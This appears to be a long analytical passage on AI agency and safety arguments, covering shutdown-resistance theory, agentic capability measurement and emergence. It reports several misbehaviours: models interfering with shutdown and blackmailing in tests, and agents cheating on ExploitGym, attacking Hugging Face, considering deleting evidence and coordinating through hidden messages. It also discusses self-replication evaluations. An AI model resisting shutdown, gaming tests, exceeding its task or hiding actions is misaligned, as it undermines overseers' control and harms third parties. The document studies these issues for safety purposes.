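With 99 outcomes, it is 99%. The theorem replaces the assumption of equal likelihood with a symmetry. Any assignment of values to the outcomes can be rearranged by swapping the values among them. If the outcomes available after shutdown can be matched with some of those available by staying on, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

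Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean, roughly, how well an optimal policy can do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the three outcomes available by staying on is worth 0.75 on average, while the single outcome of shutdown is worth 0.5. The system therefore has more power if it stays on.

The theorem concerns optimal policies in a fully specified environment, and no trained model is optimal. But Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that many imperfect ways of choosing have the same tendency if one can redirect them towards different outcomes. A more serious limit is that developers don't pick goals at random. They could reward a system for shutting down when asked, and then it wouldn't matter what most goals favour. Training may still fail to instil the intended goal. Levine, citing a later essay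 by Turner, warns that a system trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal.

The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat everything that could happen after staying on as one outcome, the 75% becomes 50%. "Staying on" can also be harmless, as when a Go player keeps more outcomes open by declining to resign. The theorem explains why resistance to shutdown wouldn't require a special survival instinct, but it gives no probability that a real model will resist.

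### Fixed rules and search

A thermostat has a goal of sorts and can't keep the room warm once unplugged, yet it does nothing to protect its plug. Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) helps explain why. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. A thermostat together with its room meets this definition, and so does a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom after a push.

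Flint's definition doesn't require search, but he also compares systems by the disturbances they can withstand and by how easily they can be redirected to another target. A system that follows a fixed rule withstands only the disturbances that its usual response corrects, so a thermostat can make up for an open window but not for a cut wire. A system that searches can compare several ways of reaching its target, including ones its designers never considered. If its model of the situation includes the off switch, it can predict that being switched off would stop it from reaching the target.

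| System | Does it maintain itself? | Does it search for ways to reach a goal? | Can it take its own shutdown into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Hardly, since it mostly follows inherited rules | No |
| Frozen Go player | No | Only within the game, if at all | No |
| Language model on a long task | No | Yes | Yes, if it reads about it |

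A Go-playing program is very good at reaching its goal but has no tendency to protect itself, because nothing on the board represents the computer it runs on. For Omohundro's argument to apply, a system must therefore be skilled at optimisation and also search over a world that contains the system itself. A language model fixing a bug, for example, might receive a notice that its server will shut down at five o'clock. It could finish the job either by saving its work before then or by cancelling the shutdown, and the instrumental argument alone doesn't determine which it will do.

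### Tests of shutdown and replacement

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the AI nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether language models resist shutdown in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it. Without that instruction, it interfered much more often. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and in some conditions a model interfered up to 97% of the time.

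The rates depended heavily on wording, so another possible explanation is that models told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown simply put the first instruction ahead of the second. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by telling models explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions and found that most models resisted less, though a few, including Grok 4, still sometimes resisted.

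Confusion therefore explains much of the resistance to shutdown, but apparently not all of it. Neither result suggests that the models valued their own survival. A model that disables a shutdown to solve one more maths problem is doing what Omohundro predicted his chess robot would do. Clearer instructions reduce the resistance because they change what counts as success.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In their best-known scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In some versions, the emails made clear that the replacement would share the model's goals. Some models still tried blackmail, although on the instrumental argument they had little reason to resist replacement.

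The models may have resorted to blackmail because they had learned from human writing how characters behave when someone threatens to get rid of them. That is a simpler explanation than a desire to survive for its own sake. The scenario was also contrived and deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. But blackmail with real emails would be harmful even if the models were playing a part. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs when it said it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it said it was being tested, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised the scenario as fiction.

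### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

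OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared software store and started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

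The agents wanted to pass the test. Each had to retrieve a piece of data that would prove it had broken in, and the group had soon worked out how to produce this data without breaking in. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject data obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the data. A fairly ordinary goal, combined with a false belief about the scoring, was therefore enough to lead the agents to attack.

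This is hard to reconcile with Jaeger's picture of programs confined to well-defined problems. The agents didn't know how OpenAI would judge them, so they formed a hypothesis and designed experiments to test it. They were wrong about the scorer, but organisms in a large world make mistakes too. One agent also remarked in its reasoning, apparently without any human prompt, that it had just spoiled its own record, and it considered deleting the evidence. This seems to conflict with Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them.

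Levine says that the goal of the attack came from another AI agent, not from a human. Jaeger could reply that the attack still served a task that OpenAI had set. Both are right, because the agents chose the attack as a means to an end that people gave them. But OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. If we call the attack an extension of the designers' purposes, we have to count something they ruled out as one of their purposes.

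### Sacrifice instead of survival

Self-preservation explains very little of what the agents did. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Others tried to trigger a reset that would have removed evidence of cheating, even though it would also have wiped part of their memory. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might give the group useful information.

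A few agents recruited others for these experiments, looking for those with little of their budget left. One recruiter argued to another agent that it had nothing to lose, since its record was already spoiled, while the result might save hundreds. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, called such behaviour "rational sacrifice".

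The instrumental argument can explain why an agent would hand over its work to another with the same task, or take a risk when its own test was already lost. It doesn't explain as well why an agent that still had something to lose would take part. Wijk and colleagues attribute the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in organisms by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species. But these agents had no evolutionary history that could have favoured self-sacrifice, so their inclination to help more likely came from training.

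One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have read requests on the message board as instructions. Together with the impossible tasks, these factors could explain much of the incident without supposing that the agents had a grand plan. But explaining the behaviour by training doesn't rule out explaining it by goals, since a machine would acquire its goals through training. It is more useful to ask how far the behaviour extends beyond this test.

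There is some evidence that it does. The Greek news site Newsbeast, in *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, reports that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including a spreadsheet test. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade thinks this suggests deeper causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had broken out of test environments or faked results. METR wants investigators to find out what motivated such behavior and how training produced those motives, which was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

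We know more about what the agents did than about why they did it. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on, to read most of the records. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes the model's analysis as "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also warn that this analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated, so the words "collective" and "sacrifice" may make the group sound more united than it was.

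### Persistence and replication

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Every important coordinator of the attack was gone by then or soon after, and the attack wound down. Nobody had to argue with or outwit the agents. Stopping them would have been much harder if they had been able to keep running on computers that OpenAI didn't control.

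A system can do harm without maintaining itself, but its ability to maintain itself affects how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can end it. To survive outside its developer's control, an AI system would need to obtain computing power and its own parameters, copy itself onto new machines and keep those copies running.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of these abilities built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The evaluation divides replication into 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the groups, or on 9 counting only the hardest versions. Models could rent computing power and copy model parameters out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that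 would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models didn't pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute said that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may complete the whole sequence much less often. If replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), though it would do better if it could retry failed steps. The tests also tell models to replicate, so they don't measure whether a model would try to on its own.

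Even a system that replicated wouldn't have to be an agent in the biological sense. Soto and Sonnenschein argue that viruses aren't agents because they can't act without a host cell, but viruses still persist and spread. A program that copies itself could depend on rented computers as a virus depends on cells. If it also earned the money to rent them, it would keep itself going without making its own parts, much as the robot vacuum cleaner does by recharging.

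Dangerous behaviour can also outlast every system that engages in it. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in June, before the attack. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents were leaving messages again. No agent needed to survive the change for this to happen, because the new ones could discover the same means of communication themselves.

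## Which safety arguments need a line and which need only a degree

People use agency in safety arguments in two ways. Some argue that a system isn't an agent, so it can't pose a particular danger. Others argue that a danger grows with something measurable, such as the number of steps a system takes without supervision, and that this quantity is low enough in the case at hand.

An argument from absence has two premises: a danger requires some property, and the system lacks that property. If both are true, the system does not pose that danger, even in situations nobody has tested. But if the property is agency, and even a thermostat has a little of it, then no machine lacks it and the argument never applies. Critics are therefore right that graded agency is too liberal for this kind of argument.

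An argument from degree doesn't need anything to score zero. Suppose a company lets a language model run commands to fix bugs. The chance that any one command does serious damage is at most 1 in 100,000, and the damage would cost at most $200,000. If the model runs n commands before a person checks its work, the expected loss is at most

n × 0.00001 × $200,000 = $2n

A company willing to risk $100 per task can therefore allow 50 commands between checks without deciding whether the model is an agent.

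The 1 in 100,000 rate is hard to establish. To be 95% confident of it, the company would need about 300,000 test commands without a serious failure. The rate also has to hold outside the tests, and the blackmail experiments suggest that it may not. Longer runs may also raise the rate, because a system that takes more steps can combine them.

Levine points out that researchers can measure how capable AI systems are becoming without first defining a goal or a belief. They use the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before a system's success rate falls to about 50%. On a set of software tasks, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The time horizon indicates how much a system could do before anyone checked, though it doesn't measure harm.

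### Tools that only report

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known argument from absence. He criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched risks from AI, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his counterexample, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore.

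According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. So the step that must be absent is carrying out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could leave this step out of most software, and saw no reason to expect a program without it to deceive anyone.

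He presents these as two modes, not as points on a scale. But he allows that a tool could gradually gain more freedom to collect data, as experience showed which human reviews were unnecessary. Each review its developers dropped would make the tool a little more like an agent, and they would need an argument from degree to justify dropping that review.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed the proposal as a kind of "Oracle", an AI that answers questions. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one commenter argued that getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier than for an agent. Another said that driving directions are probably harmless, but that someone who followed a complicated plan without understanding it could unknowingly cause a disaster. In that case the user supplies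 the step left out of the software, so leaving it out protects people only if they can judge what the tool recommends.

A systems administrator in the same discussion said he automates his work by writing a program that answers a question and then, once the answers are reliable, letting it act on them with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky himself noted that IBM's Watson could either play a quiz show or just display its candidate answers with their scores. If switching modes is that easy, a tool's lack of agency depends on how people have set it up, and they can change the setup without making the tool more intelligent.

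### Services with limits

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also rejects the picture of advanced AI as a mind inside a utility-maximising agent. He proposes thinking of AI systems as services that perform tasks. He describes agents as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*), so agency is an optional capability that some services have. Olivia Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service may still be far better than any human at its task.

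Drexler's argument therefore requires each service to be limited in scope, including how long it runs and what resources it can use, but it doesn't require the service to lack agency. These limits are quantities, so his model suits an argument from degree, although he treats agency as something a service may or may not have. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he said a technology base made up of such services could be general without itself being an agent.

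In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, written after large language models arrived, Drexler judged that his earlier model fitted reality "quite well", though the technology was very different from what he had expected. Companies do sell language models as services for particular tasks. But one model can perform many of these tasks, so the limits often come from the software and permissions around it.

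### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of argument. It divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). It claims that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such dangers.

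The proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to simple theories that fit the data well. For a given world model, each answer has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the world.

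Bengio and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning. A program that only learns the probability of each label for an image has no preference, but one that artificially gives one label double weight does. By this definition, a thermostat set to 20 degrees is presumably goal-directed too. This doesn't weaken their argument, because a thermostat has almost no intelligence and very few affordances.

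The harder problem is a system that has only a little goal-directedness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that danger were the product of the three pillars:

danger = affordances × goal-directedness × intelligence

If danger is the product of intelligence and goal-directedness, a system with no goal-directedness poses no danger, however intelligent it becomes. But if goal-directedness is only cut to a hundredth of its former level, a hundredfold increase in intelligence restores the original danger. Bengio and colleagues don't give this formula, but they say they restrict affordances as well as goal-directedness because agency isn't binary.

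They also concede that real training would only approximate the correct probabilities. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, so the system should become safer as it becomes more capable. That would be a great advantage over agents, but researchers have tried the relevant methods only on small, specialised problems.

Bengio and colleagues argue from degree about narrow agents, such as self-driving cars. They claim that these agents' limited abilities may make the risk small enough, not that the agents lack any of the pillars. They would also use the Scientist AI to check other systems, blocking an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeded a set limit. This requires a line on the probability of harm rather than on agency.

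### Profiles instead of definitions

Governance researchers who want to compare many kinds of AI system often describe each one by a profile. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, deliberately avoid a yes-or-no definition and name four characteristics that tend to increase agency:

- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without being told how.
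- Directness of impact is how far it affects the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and compile the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues are less consistent about factory robots, which they call autonomous but without agency. On their own approach, it would be better to say these robots work without human intervention but score low on underspecification, since engineers specify their movements closely.

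*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts these characteristics but looks for systems that combine them "to some significant degree". This turns the profile into a threshold, but a loose one, because people could disagree about what degree is significant.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes AI agents on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Its autonomy scale is adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0 a system acts only as its user dictates, at level 3 it does most tasks alone but relies on people for critical decisions, and at level 5 nobody oversees it. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating its own goals, and generality runs from having no useful ability to handling the full range of human cognitive tasks.

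Efficacy, one of the four scores, combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. A system with complete control of a simulation gets the same level, 3, as one with slight control over physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the weighting may need to change from case to case.

The table shows their ratings of four systems. They don't add the levels together, but the last column gives the totals to show what would happen if they did. Both language models are now old, so the ratings illustrate the method and don't describe current AI.

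| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

### What a single number leaves out

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT on every dimension, so it ranks higher whatever weights we choose. Claude and Waymo both rank above AlphaGo for the same reason. The order of the other three pairs depends on the weights. For example, Waymo leads Claude by 14 to 13 if all four dimensions count equally, but they tie at 16 if generality counts double, and Claude leads by 19 to 18 if generality counts triple. Even equal weights assume that a step on one scale matters as much as a step on any other, and nothing in the definitions of the levels supports this.

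In a sum, low scores also offset high ones. A fully autonomous controller of a power grid, with one simple goal and no other abilities, might score 5 for autonomy and efficacy but 1 for goal complexity and generality. Its total of 12 is below Claude's 13, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think systems with the highest efficacy need the strictest oversight.

They also recommend different safeguards for different dimensions. Highly autonomous systems need continuous monitoring and a way to override them, while systems with complex goals need better methods of checking what they are trying to do. General systems may need rules that cover several industries. A regulator who knew only that a system scored 14 couldn't tell which of these safeguards the system needed.

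The same problem can arise within one dimension. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of measuring five dimensions of agency, including an index of how well a system uses tools. The system gains 1 point for the best use of a tool, loses 1 for misusing one, and loses half a point for ignoring a better one, and the total is divided by the number of opportunities. With ten opportunities, a system that makes seven good uses and three misuses scores 0.4, and so does one that makes six good uses and ignores a better tool four times. If misusing a tool could delete a customer's records, the difference between three misuses and none matters far more than the score.

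Researchers don't agree on the dimensions either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares 21 works and singles out "temporal coherence" as Bent's own term, although other authors discuss memory under different names.

A single number is reasonable when it estimates one harm. The company that limits its model to 50 commands can combine the number of commands with the cost of a failure because it knows how both affect its expected loss. A different harm, such as leaking private data, would need a different calculation, and a system that is safe by one calculation could still be dangerous by the other.

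### When low-scoring parts combine

Profiles are hardest to use when a system's parts each score low. For example, a language model without tools can't run anything by itself, and the short program that repeatedly calls it and runs its commands can't plan, but together they may work on a task for hours.

So we can't infer that a system lacks agency from the fact that each of its parts lacks it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and tell it what happened. The user would supply the goal and the actions, and the Scientist AI would supply the intelligence. Bengio and colleagues suggest a second copy could block dangerous answers, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

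Limits on each part don't necessarily limit the whole either. If the company runs 1,000 copies of its model and allows each one 50 commands, together they can run 50,000. The expected loss could then reach $100,000, and the chance of at least one serious failure could be as high as 50%. If the copies exchange information, even the rate of 1 in 100,000 may be wrong, because the company measured it on copies working alone.

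The attack on Hugging Face shows that this can happen in practice. Each agent was rather like one of Drexler's services, with its own task and a limited budget, until the agents pooled their work. The bounds failed because nobody enforced them, so a safety argument based on bounded services also has to cover the connections between them.

We therefore have to grade the deployed system to decide whether a product is safe to run. This includes the model's instructions, memory, tools and permissions, any other systems it can communicate with, and the people who check its work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar conclusion because tools can make a model more effective and memory can let it pursue more complex goals. They recommend regularly reassessing particular deployments.

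A developer deciding whether to release a model can't grade deployments that don't exist yet. It needs an estimate of what the model could do in the most capable system that someone might realistically build around it. For any one dimension, we can write this as

potential(M) = max over w in W of s(M, w)

A system's score depends on both the model and the software and permissions around the model. Testers can try only some of the setups people could realistically build, so the highest score they find may be lower than the highest score possible with those setups. Better tools could raise the score later without any change to the model.

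The size of W depends partly on the developer. A company running a model on its own computers can refuse to connect it to certain tools and can cut off users who misuse it. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can do neither, so an argument that relied on those restrictions no longer holds. A customer who adds a payment tool to an approved system has also changed w, and should have the system assessed again even though the model is the same.

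## Whether agentic capability appears abruptly in trained models

Even if a developer knows how much a model could do with the best software around it, somebody still has to decide how much is too much. That would be easier if the ability to carry out long tasks without help appeared suddenly as models improved. Earlier models would clearly lack it and later ones would clearly have it, so a regulator could draw a line anywhere in the gap without defending an exact number. If the ability grows smoothly, there is no gap, and somebody has to choose where to draw the line.

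### All-or-nothing scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. On a typical graph, accuracy stays near chance as models grow, then climbs steeply.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an arithmetic test gives credit only if every digit of the answer is right. A model that gets steadily better at individual digits will score almost nothing for a long time and then improve rapidly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as

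A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

If most of a model's answers fall just short of the pass mark, a larger model whose answers are only slightly better can pass much more often. When Schaeffer and his colleagues plotted the same results with continuous scores, most of the curves became smooth. But they allowed that some jumps might be real, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out.

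Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, rather than by their size. On two multiple-choice exams, it replaces accuracy with two other metrics, the probability a model gives to the correct answer and a measure of squared error. Both still begin to improve only when the loss falls below a certain level.

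Even a real jump in performance can be predictable. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted exam questions by difficulty. As models grew, they got worse at the hard questions before getting better, while on the easy questions they improved, got worse and then improved again. At first these trends cancelled out, so the average score stayed flat. The average rose sharply once the models began improving on the easy questions again, and Wu and Lo could estimate in advance the model scale at which this would happen.

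Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add numbers that differ only in their random starting point. Their results fall into two clusters, even when they are graded with a continuous error score instead of on exact answers. So models may either have an ability or clearly lack it, without there being a particular size at which they gain it. A regulator who set a threshold by size would then group models that have the ability with models that lack it.

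Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracks several continuous quantities, including the length and variety of the words a model produces, and finds that they shift suddenly at the same time. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

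These experiments use exam questions, sums and small text generators. They show that a network can change abruptly, which makes a sudden rise in agentic ability more believable, but they don't test for one. A jump would also be hard to recognise from a single model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people have only ever used large models. They would see the abilities, but nothing would look sudden because they would have no smaller models that lacked them for comparison.

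### Five hundred steps in a row

Success rates on long tasks can rise steeply even when nothing changes suddenly inside the model. If a task requires n independent steps, as self-replication does, and the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
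| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An improvement in the per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% is hardly noticeable in tests of single steps, but someone who tests the same models only on the 500-step task will see them go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

If a model completes each step independently with probability p, its chance of finishing a task falls to 50% at ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task it can finish half the time about ten times as long. If the error rate falls at a constant percentage rate, this task length therefore grows exponentially.

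A model can make the same gain by correcting more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it goes wrong on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in failure, and its chance of finishing 500 steps is again 61%. Better error correction seems to be part of what has happened. METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes models' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

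### What time horizons show

METR's 50% time horizon, which Levine cites, has grown very quickly but fairly regularly. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated it with 228 tasks, mostly in software.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
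| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Growth has sped up, but no one model in the table marks a break. Suppose a regulator had drawn a line at four hours. GPT-5 would be below it and Opus 4.5 above it, but 240 minutes is well inside both confidence intervals. (In a separate note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that comparisons between models are a bit more certain than these intervals suggest.)

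The growth rate of models' time horizons is easier to establish than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This is a problem for anyone setting a threshold, because they need to know a particular model's horizon.

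A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. A model that improved at a constant rate could appear to advance abruptly over the first range and then slow down.

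### How much the success rate matters

A horizon also depends on how often the model has to succeed. In a follow-up on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. METR calculates the horizon for any success rate p as

h_p = h₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, its 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes and its 99% horizon about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method. Still, "a twelve-hour model" and "a twenty-second model" could describe the same system, depending on how much failure one can tolerate.

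These figures also show that the 500-step calculation is too simple. If independent slips at a constant rate were the only cause of failure, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). For Opus 4.6 it is ten times, probably because tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Success on a single task may therefore rise suddenly from one model to the next, while the average over many tasks rises gradually.

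METR warns that the choice of curve also affects the estimates. Other reasonable fits lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. With only the private tasks, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes.

### Where the tasks run out

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take 8 hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A sudden jump above 16 hours could therefore have gone unnoticed.

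In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

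At any one time, models have different horizons for other kinds of work. METR's note on limitations puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Records of real work also show gradual improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the real tasks agents can complete are shorter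 than benchmarks suggest, and that their length is growing more slowly. If he is right, a threshold based on benchmark results would count agents as capable of much of this work too early, though it might still be right for tasks that resemble the benchmark.

### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen steadily. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 in Epoch's tables, and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 167 for OpenAI's newer model. The increase is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch reports since 2024.

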